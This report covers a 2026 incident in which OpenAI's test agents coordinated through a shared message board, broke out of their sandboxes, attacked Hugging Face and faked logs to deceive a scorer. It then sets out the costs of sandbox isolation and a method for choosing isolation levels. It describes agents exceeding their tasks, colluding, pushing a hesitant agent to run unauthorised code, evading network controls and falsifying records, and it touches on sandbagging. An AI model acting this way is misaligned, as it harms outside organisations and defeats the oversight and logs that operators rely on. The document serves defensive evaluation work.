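OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

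As in AISI's July test, separate sandboxes didn't prevent this. The agents also divided up the work, with one sending hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the group. An agent working alone could not have run some of these experiments.

The messages also influenced what agents were willing to do. Of 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but wanted to help the other agents and expected to benefit from what the group learned. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it doubted it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.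 This resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from another agent in the same test rather than an outside attacker.

Communication between runs also makes test results harder to interpret. When testers calculate an upper bound on the escape rate from a series of failed attempts, they assume that the attempts are independent. If one agent in a thousand finds a way out and posts it, the others can use it, and an escape rate measured on isolated agents would be far too low.

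### A trusted service inside the boundary

OpenAI's network controls blocked the direct connection on 9 July, but the agents got past them through Artifactory, which the controls treated as a permitted service. Artifactory is a large piece of software made by another company, JFrog, and it accepted requests from models that OpenAI was testing for their ability to find flaws. JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with reporting eight vulnerabilities (Willison, 2026).

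In early July, OpenAI blocked the flaw it had found, and within two days agents were using other flaws. Fixing one flaw at a time is normal practice in security and can work when attackers need weeks to find the next one. It gives much less protection against hundreds of agents that search in parallel and share their results.

On 19 July, agents running a different model, from the same family as the later GPT-6 Astra, found key material that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory anyone could read. They used it to create new administrator credentials. Deleting an intruder's accounts had little effect while the keys were still valid and accessible.

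### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July responders discovered that somebody had taken administrator control of Artifactory, and cyber tests restarted two days later.

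OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board and of how much the communication between agents mattered. The responders on 27 June had described it correctly eight days earlier, but that knowledge didn't reach the people at the company who decided when to restart the tests.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That fairly describes 11 to 19 July, when OpenAI did not notice that its agents were attacking another company. In June, however, the monitoring worked, and the mistake was in the decision that followed, which better detectors alone would not have corrected.

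### What the agents were trying to do

Hugging Face, which could see the attack only from outside, believed that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they had read the published ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check whether they had exploited the intended flaw.

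OpenAI's version of the test did not include such a check. The agents could have submitted their flags and passed, and they gained nothing from the attack. OpenAI acknowledges this in its shorter account, published the same day as its technical report.

The motive affects what an operator should do to prevent a repeat. The agents already had the answers and wanted something more, so besides hiding the answers better, an operator has to address the situation that made cheating attractive. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of the 198 may be impossible. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. Removing broken tasks, or giving agents an accepted way to report them, would take much less work than rebuilding a network, but it would not help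 with tasks that are solvable but very hard.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents also tried to falsify the records of their own runs, faking the output of some commands in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (roughly 7%). The fakes they found were all small tests. In the cases they examined, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer and never about deceiving people.

OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the outside review, because OpenAI supplied the transcripts that contained the faked output. Both could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different record, but OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy. To fake the output, agents broke out of their containers and replaced part of the software that ran their commands. A log made inside the sandbox is therefore weak evidence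 of what a capable agent did there, and operators need a second record that the agent can't reach.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and at first cut off all outbound network access from its research containers. It later removed Artifactory from that environment. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model. The table lists the main failures and the changes OpenAI announced in August, some of which were still in progress.

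| Layer | What failed | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| Separation between runs | Agents exchanged messages and files through a shared service | Isolating, restricting or replacing services that sandboxes can reach |
| Host | Agents left containers and became root on the machines beneath them | VM-based sandboxes for high-risk or untrusted code |
| Network | Artifactory contacted the internet for the agents | No direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work, except through a cache for specific needs; separate controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster |
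| Monitoring | OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face | Monitors that read models' reasoning and actions during training and testing |
| Response | Staff let a suspicious run continue | A pause if staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false |

The rule about pauses addresses the June mistake. The responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so the new rule would have required them to pause the run. OpenAI is also working on software that ends a test if nobody answers an alert.

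OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It made this estimate knowing about the incident, so the estimate doesn't show how well the monitors would detect unfamiliar behaviour. The monitors also depend on what models write in their reasoning. The agents in this incident discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. Fortune (2026) cites research showing that such reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

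In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround its models in Codex reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than 1% of the earlier rate. If this result holds up, much of the behaviour depended on how OpenAI had set up the test. Evaluators still need a strong sandbox, since they often test models without such instructions.

In September 2026, after the August repairs, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the filter on DNS lookups. Like the use of Artifactory, this was an indirect route through a service that programs normally need.

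### What OpenAI's account leaves out

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents happened to coincide. There is good evidence for each factor, but weaker evidence that the combination was rare. Agents built a message board in May and another within two days of the July repairs. More than a fifth of the ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent.

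Evidence of similar behaviour elsewhere emerged after OpenAI published its report. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Nolan (2026) adds that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

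According to Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other websites for unauthorised communication. Reuters notes that this was not hacking, so these cases are much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face. But because agents used unapproved channels in many places besides Artifactory, the July message board is harder to explain as a peculiarity of one service or one test.

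Forlini points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents and contains less technical evidence than Hugging Face's. The prompts were one of the seven questions Wijk and colleagues investigated. They matter because the AISI and Trajectory Labs incidents suggest that faulty instructions, or orders never to give up, can contribute to agents breaking through the boundary.

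The outside review is the best check on OpenAI's account, but its scope was limited. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined almost nothing from before 7 July. Their scope excluded training, the safeguards, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's response. They could not run the research model themselves, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge considering how their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

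Their findings on the agents' motives and cooperation therefore have independent support. Only OpenAI describes the warnings in May and June and claims that training strengthened the behaviour. OpenAI had some reason to play down the warnings, but its account of them is more credible because its report includes the damaging decision of 27 June.

The US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September to raise concerns about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. METR has argued that outside researchers should investigate such incidents more broadly, examining whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and to require deep access to the company.

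## What isolation costs in speed, money and usefulness

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it would run high-risk code in VMs and cut off most internet access for high-risk work. A VM usually needs more memory and more time to start than a container, and an agent without internet access can do less than a connected one.

### Start-up time

Published start-up times for a container range from a tenth of a second to a minute and a half, mainly because researchers time different things.

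*A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021) measured isolation software almost by itself, starting each platform 300 times and timing it from launch to exit. A Docker container took about 0.1 seconds without the Docker daemon and about 0.25 seconds more with it. A Firecracker microVM took about 0.35 seconds, and an ordinary QEMU VM took less. The operating system in these VMs was altered to shut down as soon as it started, so a VM that loads a desktop and its background services takes longer.

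In *Firecracker*, Amazon engineers Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) ranked their own microVM fastest to start. According to *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms*, they measured only until the VM's kernel sent a signal partway through start-up.

In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) measured the full time needed to get a working container, with its files already on the machine, and averaged five runs. They work for Edera, which makes a competing product, and *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparative security study, does not treat Edera's performance figures as authoritative. The table shows Moore and Zenla's results beside those from 2021.

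| Sandbox | Start and exit, 2021 | Complete container start, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Docker container | 0.10 s | 0.57 s |
| gVisor | 0.19 s | 0.68 s |
| Kata Containers | 0.60 s | 1.9 s |
| Firecracker microVM | 0.35 s | 2.4 s |
| QEMU full VM | Under 0.35 s, with a stripped-down system | Not tested |

Docker, gVisor and Kata rank in the same order in both columns, which makes the vendor's figures more credible. Firecracker is slower than Kata only in the second column, probably because Moore and Zenla also counted the time to start a container inside the microVM. The documentation for Ray, software that spreads computing work over many machines, claims that gVisor starts in "tens of milliseconds" but doesn't specify a workload.

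All these times are short compared with the time needed to prepare a real task. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed paper, reports that it took about 90 seconds to get a container ready for a programming task, with the right project and software in place. Most of that delay has little to do with isolation.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, launched 8,192 containers across ten machines. When each machine had to download and unpack a container's complete files before starting it, the whole job took over 60 minutes. When the containers fetched files only as they needed them, it took about 35 minutes, as fast as having everything stored locally. Programs in the sampled containers read only 4% to 13% of the files' data. A team with slow sandboxes may therefore save more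 time by changing how it delivers files than by choosing weaker isolation.

### When a slow start matters

Suppose one sandbox starts in 1 second and a stricter one in 60 seconds (both times are assumptions). If the agent then works for 30 minutes, or 1,800 seconds, the totals are 1,801 and 1,860 seconds:

1,860 ÷ 1,801 ≈ 1.03

The stricter sandbox adds about 3%. If the agent works for only 20 seconds, the totals are 21 and 80 seconds:

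80 ÷ 21 ≈ 3.8

The short run takes about 3.8 times as long. Agents on DeepSeek's platform are closer to the first case, since half of its containers last longer than 17 minutes.

In an evaluation of 1,000 test items, the extra 59 seconds per item adds up to more than 16 hours if the items run one after another. Running 100 at a time cuts the delay to about ten minutes, but requires enough memory for 100 sandboxes at once.

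Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to delay. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, each model update required 128 task attempts, each in its own sandbox. A simple training program waits for the slowest attempt before updating the model, so one late sandbox can leave expensive GPUs idle.

Yuan and colleagues built a lighter sandbox that cut preparation time from about 90 seconds to 24. With their smallest model, the average time per attempt fell from 367 seconds to 273. Models trained with either kind of sandbox scored within a percentage point of each other on a standard programming test. They claim the lighter sandbox doesn't sacrifice isolation, but it mainly gives each agent a private view of the files. It still relies on the shared kernel and exposes some of the host's system folders inside the sandbox, so it would be a poor choice for a model that might attack its surroundings.

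Developers can also reduce waiting without weakening the barrier. Some training systems start new attempts while slow ones are still running. Operators can start sandboxes early and keep them idle, though they still occupy memory. For very short tasks, DeepSeek reuses the same container, with a best-effort clean-up after each task. This removes the start-up delay, but something from one task may remain in the container during the next.

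Big clusters can launch sandboxes very quickly. *Announcing Native Sandboxing in Ray* (Moritz, Kim and Zhang, 2026) reports starting 100,000 gVisor sandboxes in 20 seconds on thousands of machines, an average of 5,000 per second. DeepSeek reports a similar rate on about 160 machines. Both figures are self-reported, and neither shows how long a single sandbox takes to start.

### Slowdown while the agent works

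Once a sandbox is running, pure calculation is hardly slower than on an ordinary machine. In the 2021 measurements, a program that checked for prime numbers ran at nearly the same speed on every platform. Moore and Zenla found the same for Docker, gVisor and Kata, but Firecracker ran at half speed in their test, which they attributed to poor use of its four processor cores.

Isolation slows file and network access more. In 2021, gVisor and Kata reached at most half the disk speed of the other platforms, although a newer file-sharing component brought Kata level with QEMU. Docker lost about 10% of the machine's network speed, and typical VMs lost about 25%. gVisor had the worst network performance, with response times three to four times as long as its competitors'.

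*Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020), a peer-reviewed comparison, also found no platform that was best for everything. In its tests, Firecracker was slow to respond over the network, while gVisor was slower at managing memory and sending streams of data. Both products have changed since then, so a team would do better to time its own tasks than to rely on these rankings.

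Isolation won't noticeably slow many agents, because they spend most of their time waiting for the model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on healthcare agents, reports that gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, while a call to the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. Reading files took 20–40% longer, but these agents rarely had to wait for a file.

But stronger isolation can considerably slow an agent that repeatedly compiles a large program. In Moore and Zenla's test, building the Linux kernel took at least 50% longer under gVisor or Kata than under Docker. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a rival sandbox, adds that gVisor can have compatibility problems with build tools, because some of them depend on fine details of how Linux behaves.

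A slow sandbox can also lower a test score. DeepSeek ran a chess-playing agent on a machine where other sandboxes were using half the capacity, and each step took 45% longer. Changing how the machine allocated processor time cut the delay to 17%. If the agent has a fixed time for each move, the delay could make it lose games it would otherwise win, and an evaluator might blame the model.

### Memory and money

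Because agents wait so much, their sandboxes leave the processor mostly idle. Huang and colleagues found that about 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor capacity they requested. An operator can therefore put far more sandboxes on a machine than the requested capacity would allow. Memory is harder to share, because a sandbox keeps its files and programs in memory between commands. *TideSand* (2026), a system for packing more agents onto a machine, is based on the same observation.

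DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one machine. Its largest jobs request about 32,000 sandboxes, which would fill 10 machines as containers or 40 as microVMs. This is only a rough guide to how much more hardware stronger isolation needs, since the two kinds of sandbox do different work and neither per-machine figure is a hard limit.

Part of the difference is wasted memory, because the host and each microVM can keep separate copies of the same file, and a microVM doesn't automatically return memory it has finished with. DeepSeek cut peak memory use by 40% by letting microVMs share one copy of common files, although peak processor use rose from 27% to 41%. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* warns that sharing memory like this weakens the boundary between VMs. DeepSeek limits the risk by sharing only files that the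 sandboxes can't change.

MicroVMs built on KVM also need hardware features that many rented cloud machines don't offer, because those machines are VMs themselves. A customer may have to rent a whole physical machine instead. Moore and Zenla put the starting price at more than $4 an hour on Amazon's cloud, compared with less than one cent an hour for the smallest ordinary machine. The physical machine is much larger and can hold many sandboxes, so the price gap per sandbox is far smaller. But a small team that needs only one or two sandboxes would still pay for the whole machine.

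Weak isolation can also make a system less reliable. One of DeepSeek's agents ran an ordinary text search over every file visible to it, which triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. A crash like that stops every container that shares the kernel. DeepSeek runs its containers inside VMs, partly for security, and this also keeps such a crash from reaching the physical machine.

### What an agent can't do offline

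An agent without internet access can't install a missing tool, look up how a new version of a program works or use a live service such as a booking site. Giving the same agent the same tasks with and without a connection would measure how much this lowers its success. *DoGBench* (2026) offers less direct evidence. Its agents decide whether a change to a program requires new documentation, and write it if so.

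The researchers ran the agents offline and examined 683 runs on items that no agent had solved. In 73 of these runs, the agent made network requests that were blocked. In 63 of the 73, it could have answered correctly without the connection, and the requests were usually to install software or check its work. In only 10 runs, or 1.5% of the 683, did the agent request outside information that it needed to answer correctly.

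The true loss may be larger. The audit can't detect cases where an agent needed information but never tried to fetch it, and an agent that can't install a checking tool may miss its own mistakes. Documentation tasks also supply most of what the agent needs, so isolation could do much more harm in a hacking task that depends on a specialised tool.

Some tasks are impossible offline. *cua-speedrun* (2026) examined OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer. Three reviewers agreed that 295 of the tasks didn't require a live public service. An evaluator who takes OSWorld offline would therefore have to drop or rebuild about a fifth of it.

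Strict sandboxes can also stop ordinary features of a developer's computer from working inside them. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 tests of what worked in five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on macOS. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, the researchers' own product, passed 19, while the other three passed 12. The lower scores partly reflect different purposes, since one of the three, Shuru, only runs individual tool calls for an agent that stays on the host. The tests also don't measure whether an agent would finish its work, since it might never need a missing feature.

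### How restrictions distort a test

AISI left the internet open in its July 2026 cyber range test because it wanted to measure what a model could do for a capable human attacker, who would have the same access. An agent tested offline might fail only because it lacks a scanning program that anyone can download in a minute. The testers might then conclude that the model is harmless, when a criminal with an internet connection could use it to do damage. Failure offline is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, though success offline still shows that it has one.

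AISI says open access is common practice in tests of the most advanced models. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Open internet access can also make a model look better than it is. *DoGBench* allowed web access in an early pilot, and 26 of 85 runs (31%) found the official answer online. At AISI, later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left on a public website, so their results no longer measured what each could do alone.

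AISI's argument is strongest for tools and public knowledge, which real attackers use freely, but evaluators can copy many of these into the sandbox in advance. The exception is access to real people and companies, which no test should attack without their permission. Realism therefore justifies adding tools and information to the sandbox more often than it justifies connecting the sandbox to the internet.

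Isolation can also distort a test by helping the model recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call "evaluation awareness". AISI is particularly concerned that a model might then sandbag, or underperform on purpose, so that testers underestimate its dangerous abilities. A model might also follow rules more carefully than it would in real use, a possibility Anthropic couldn't rule out in its Siren test.

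Removing identifying details, as AISI did with OpenClaw, can leave a sandbox suspiciously empty. Real computers have old files, half-finished projects and other users. Evaluators can invent such details, but this takes work and has its own risks. One of Anthropic's incidents began when a fictional company's name matched a real company's web address. Evaluators could check whether the details help by running the same task with and without them and comparing how often the model mentions being tested.

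### Substitutes for the internet

A package mirror lets agents install software, the ability most often missing in *DoGBench*. DeepSeek lets each task use particular mirrors, for example the one for Python packages but not the one for JavaScript. Its agents also used mirrors to cheat. Some fetched code from GitHub through a service meant for Go packages. Others installed newer releases of a package, looking for a finished version of the code they were supposed to write. A mirror frozen at the right date would block the newer releases, but someone still has to check that the older packages don't contain the answer.

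Testers can also save web pages in advance and serve the copies inside the sandbox. Every agent then sees the same pages, whereas live sites change, go offline or restrict access between tests. A saved manual is as useful as the live one. But the agent can't follow a link to a page that nobody saved, so saved pages work best when testers can predict what an agent will need. An agent that solves the problem in an unexpected way may be penalised because the pages it needs are missing.

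Simulated services, such as the mock email in Claw-Eval, let the agent act as well as read. If the people are simulated too, as in AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, no real person is at risk. But a simulation responds only in ways its builders planned for, and a model may recognize that it is simulated, as some agents did at Trajectory Labs.

Such environments can also take up a lot of storage. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026), a paper on training agents to use computers, reports that a fresh Docker copy of its environment took 12.3 seconds to launch and used 6.6 GiB of storage. An optimised version launched in 1.7 seconds and used 12.5 MiB. At those sizes, 1,000 environments would need about 7 terabytes with the Docker copies or about 13 gigabytes with the optimised version.

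A mirror and saved manuals probably replace most of what an agent loses by working offline on a technical task. If the task involves other people, a simulation is usually the only responsible choice, though it is the least faithful of these substitutes.

### The work of building and maintaining environments

People have to build both the substitutes and the sandboxes. In one week in early 2026, DeepSeek's containers used more than 102,000 different task workspaces. Huang and colleagues call building that many by hand "impractical", so DeepSeek has agents build them inside its sandboxes. Its researchers wrote rules for these agents and built a platform to check their work. The researchers also have to delete what these agents leave behind, because a leftover file could give a later agent the answer.

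Yuan and colleagues saved labour by keeping only the tasks that worked with the default installation, roughly 20,000 of the 50,000 in one collection. They dropped the rest because those tasks needed more preparation or checking.

Stronger isolation takes more work to install. To use gVisor with Ray, an administrator has to install several helper programs on every machine and, on one common version of Linux, compile one of them from source code. Moritz and colleagues report that even then, Ray rejects tasks from Harbor, a framework for testing coding agents, if they need a GPU, an allowlist or a Compose file. A team with such tasks would have to rewrite them or use a different sandbox.

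Work on a sandbox continues after installation because agents keep finding gaps. When DeepSeek blocked access to files that might contain answers, one agent tried to reach them through an unusual disk operation. The attempt damaged the file system and forced it to shut down. DeepSeek continues to tighten its controls as its models change, and does not expect any single mechanism to stop all such behaviour.

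## Choosing an isolation level

AISI published its sandboxing protocol in 2025 to help evaluators decide how much isolation a test needs and then set it up. The public summary treats tools, host and network as separate choices and recommends a more secure sandbox for a more capable model or a test with higher stakes. The summary doesn't number the levels or match kinds of test to fixed settings. Technical leads and "senior responsible owners", the UK government's term for the people accountable for a project, decide case by case. Involving both is sensible, because an engineer under deadline pressure may underrate a risk, and an official may not know that a Docker setting has given the agent internet access.

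METR does publish fixed levels, the "standard" and "strict" settings on Hawk. The table sets them out along AISI's three axes.

| Axis | "Standard" | "Strict" |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Provider-run tools such as web search allowed | Requests for provider-run tools rejected, if Hawk's operator has turned this on |
| Host | Usually an ordinary container | No privileged containers, and gVisor or a microVM between the agent and the host's kernel |
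| Network | Off unless the task's own files open it | Off unless the settings for the whole evaluation open it |

METR tells testers to use "strict" for every evaluation that can run that way, and most can without changes. If Hawk can't apply one of the controls, it doesn't start the run. One exception is a task that needs a GPU. Hawk's hardened sandboxes can't provide one, so a tester can permit an ordinary container. If the task also runs untrusted code, METR advises compensating for the weaker host isolation by cutting off internet access, monitoring more closely, requiring human approval of actions or using dedicated machines.

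### From the task to the settings

A team can begin by listing what the agent will use. "Internet access" is too broad an entry for this list. AISI gave its agents internet access in July 2026 partly so that they could download tools. If the testers had listed those tools by name, they could have copied them into the sandbox instead.

The team then writes down the worst thing the model could plausibly do with everything on the list. The entry should be specific and identify who would be harmed, such as "the agent publishes a malicious package and strangers install it". A vague entry such as "misuse of the network" gives the team no reason to restrict anything. Since July, AISI has recommended assuming that a capable model may try to act beyond its remit, and limiting in advance how far it could get. It writes that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

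Once the team has identified the threat, it can choose host isolation and network restrictions separately. A stronger VM would not stop a malicious package from sending data out over the network. An attack on the kernel calls for stronger host isolation, even if the agent is offline.

Network access has useful settings between off and fully open. At the "strict" level, METR can send traffic through a proxy that lets an agent fetch pages and files from named sites but blocks most requests that would submit data. An agent can copy a project from GitHub through this proxy but can't upload changes to it. A rule like that would probably have blocked the ordinary route for making the malicious code change in AISI's July test. But an agent can still send data out by hiding it in the address of a page it requests.

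### Logging, alerts and shutdown

An agent can still misuse whatever is inside a well-chosen boundary, so an isolation level should also include a log of the agent's actions, alerts for suspicious behavior and a way to stop the run.

The record has to be kept outside the sandbox, since OpenAI's agents faked the output of commands inside theirs. Hawk's proxy logs requests, but if a tester opens the whole internet to a gVisor sandbox, the traffic no longer passes through the proxy, so the runs that most need a request log could have none.

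Thorough recording can slow programs down. On METR's most restricted Kata network, each program waits until the system has recorded its start. In one measurement by METR, a loop that launched programs one after another started about 35 a second, compared with about 410 on an open network without the wait. The delay would hardly affect an agent that spends most of its time waiting for the model, but it could badly slow one that compiles software.

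Good alerts fire on events that a normal run shouldn't produce, such as a connection attempt in an offline test. Even these events can be innocent, as when the offline agents in *DoGBench* tried to install software. An engineer woken by every attempt would soon ignore the alerts. A team could log single attempts and pause the run when an agent persists or tries an unusual route. Someone also needs the authority to end the run without asking permission. In June, OpenAI's staff correctly recognised suspicious activity but let it continue.

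The way to stop a run should not depend on anything the agent controls. Hawk has one command that ends a run gracefully and another that destroys it immediately. For high-risk runs, METR also recommends that a person review tool calls live and be able to end the run. Shutting down the sandbox doesn't undo what the agent has done outside it. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there and to notify the users the agents had contacted. A shutdown plan should therefore list the credentials to revoke and the outside organisations to contact.

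### Testing the boundary from inside

Before the real run, a tester should use the agent's own account and tools to check that it can reach a permitted site and that it cannot reach a forbidden one. Both checks are needed because a sandbox that blocks everything would pass the second but ruin the run.

Tests of a sandbox can give misleading results. In some Hawk sandboxes, every outside connection seems to succeed because the proxy accepts it before contacting the destination, so the tester has to wait for a reply from the destination. Inside gVisor, some features that an ordinary container locks down appear to be open, because gVisor imitates them without giving the agent access to the host's versions. METR advises judging an escape by whether the agent reached the host, not by whether a dangerous-looking feature is visible.

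The sandbox can also change after the test. Docker starts each container from a template called an image, and the publisher can put a new image under the same name. AISI suggests specifying the image by its unique fingerprint to control when updates arrive. The team then has to change the fingerprint to receive security fixes, and should repeat the boundary test after each change.

A simple script can confirm that a connection is blocked, but it won't look for a way around the block. AISI learned much more about its own platform by telling OpenClaw to investigate it. A team can do the same with the model it plans to test, if it puts a second sandbox around the first.

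### Reviewing the choice for each new model

AISI deliberately chose its open internet setting for earlier models but didn't reconsider it in time for Mythos 5. A new model should therefore trigger a review, even if the task and the sandbox haven't changed. Turning off a classifier, adding a tool or greatly raising the token budget should also trigger one, since each can make the same model more dangerous.

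The review will be quick for most tasks. The team rereads the sentence it wrote about the worst plausible action and asks whether the new model could do something worse. It then repeats the test from inside the sandbox, because the new model may get past a boundary that stopped the old one.

Loosening isolation should take more effort than tightening it. On Hawk, a tester can give one task in a set a stricter level than the others but not a looser one. A task that needs a looser level has to go into a separate evaluation, where a reviewer is more likely to notice it.

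### Weighing the costs

A simple formula helps in comparing two levels:

total cost = running cost + usefulness lost + (number of runs × chance of a harmful action per run × loss from one)

The part in brackets is the expected loss, meaning the average loss if the team could repeat the whole evaluation many times.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a team plans 1,000 runs. Using a plain container with open internet costs $200 and loses no usefulness. Using a microVM with no internet costs $1,000 plus $4,000 in lost usefulness, mostly staff time spent copying tools into it, but reduces the chance of a harmful action by 90%.

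| Situation | Chance per run in the container | Loss from one harmful action | Total cost, container | Total cost, microVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, little at stake | 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | $1,200 | $5,100 |
| Stronger model, little at stake | 1 in 1,000 | $100,000 | $100,200 | $15,000 |
| Weak model, valuable data within reach | 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $100,200 | $15,000 |

The container is the better choice in the first row and a poor one in the other two, though it costs the same in all three. A hundredfold rise in the chance of harm increases the expected loss as much as a hundredfold rise in the size of the loss. A team can therefore come to need stronger isolation by giving a weak agent a password that grants more access, even if the model stays the same.

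With these figures, the microVM becomes cheaper once the expected loss in the container passes about $5,300. For a loss of $100,000, that is a chance of about 1 in 19,000 per run. No team is likely to measure a chance that small, since it would take about 56,000 runs without a harmful action to be 95% confident that the true rate was lower. The formula is therefore more useful for finding the point where the choice changes than for calculating what an evaluation will cost. A team that can't argue convincingly that its risk is well below that point should choose the stricter level.

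The formula also treats all losses as if the team would bear them. The maintainer whom AISI's agent targeted did not benefit from the test and had no say in its risk. An average is also a poor guide when a single failure could be irreversible. Some actions therefore call for a fixed limit, however favourable the formula's result. Anthropic appears to have applied such a limit when it judged the blast radius of Mythos Preview too high for release.

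### What AISI's counts imply for repeated runs

A risk that looks tolerable in one run can become close to certain over many. In AISI's July test, 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 contained out-of-scope actions, as did 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. If these were the true rates and every run were independent, the chance of at least one such run in twenty would be:

Mythos 5: 1 − (34/43)²⁰ ≈ 99%

GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 − (34/35)²⁰ ≈ 44%

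The second figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single run. One case in 35 is consistent with a true rate of about 0.1% to 15%. Over twenty runs, the chance of at least one case would then be roughly 1% to 96%.

The runs were not independent either. Later agents reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left online. Willison, drawing on AISI's technical report, describes an agent leaving a fake automated message to tell the next AI agent that its malicious code change had been approved. Suppose, as an extreme case, that only one of Mythos 5's nine bad runs went wrong by itself and the other eight did so because of what it had left behind. The rate for an isolated agent would then be 1 in 43, and the chance of at least one bad run in twenty isolated runs would fall from 99% to about 38%.

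Shared causes also distort the sum. If the testers use a faulty prompt for twenty runs, most of the runs may go wrong together. If they correct the prompt, perhaps none will, so an average of the two cases describes neither.

A team also can't apply these rates to its own tasks. AISI's agents worked on a hard hacking challenge with open internet access, no classifiers and, in some runs, a faulty prompt. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other conditions. In addition, the rates are for out-of-scope actions, while the cost formula needs the chance of a harmful action. AISI found no harm from the out-of-scope actions in any of the 122 runs.

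The calculation still justifies some easy precautions. A team can start with three runs and read the transcripts before launching the other seventeen. It can also stop the whole batch at the first out-of-scope action, and give each agent separate accounts and storage so that one bad run doesn't affect the rest.

### Three cases

The table applies the procedure to three evaluations.

| | Mathematics questions with Python | Cyber range with classifiers off | Test of container escape |
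|---|---|---|---|
| What the task needs | Python and a few libraries | A shell, hacking tools and simulated targets | A deliberately weak container and a secret file outside it |
| Worst plausible action | Attacking a website that holds the answers | Attacking real people or companies | Taking over the testers' own machines |
| Tools | Python, without web search | Shell, without provider-run tools | Shell, without provider-run tools |
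| Host | Updated container, or gVisor or a microVM for a strong model | VMs | Weak container inside a well-secured VM |
| Network | None | Internal network, with hacking tools copied in | None beyond the VM |
| Alerts and shutdown | Log connection attempts; end runs that exceed a time limit | Live monitor that can block actions; a person on call | Alert on any traffic from the VM to the outside; destroy the VM from outside |

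**Mathematics** tasks are very nearly harmless with the network off. They may not be with an open connection, as Epoch AI found when agents looking for the answers to mathematics problems began probing its website. A tool that only runs Python is less restrictive than it sounds, because a Python program can start other programs and open network connections.

Even a tiny chance of harm justifies the stricter setting here, because isolation adds almost no overhead and barely reduces the agent's usefulness. The testers can install the libraries when they build the container's template, and calculations run at nearly full speed under gVisor. The most likely mistake is using a custom Compose file without the line that turns off the network.

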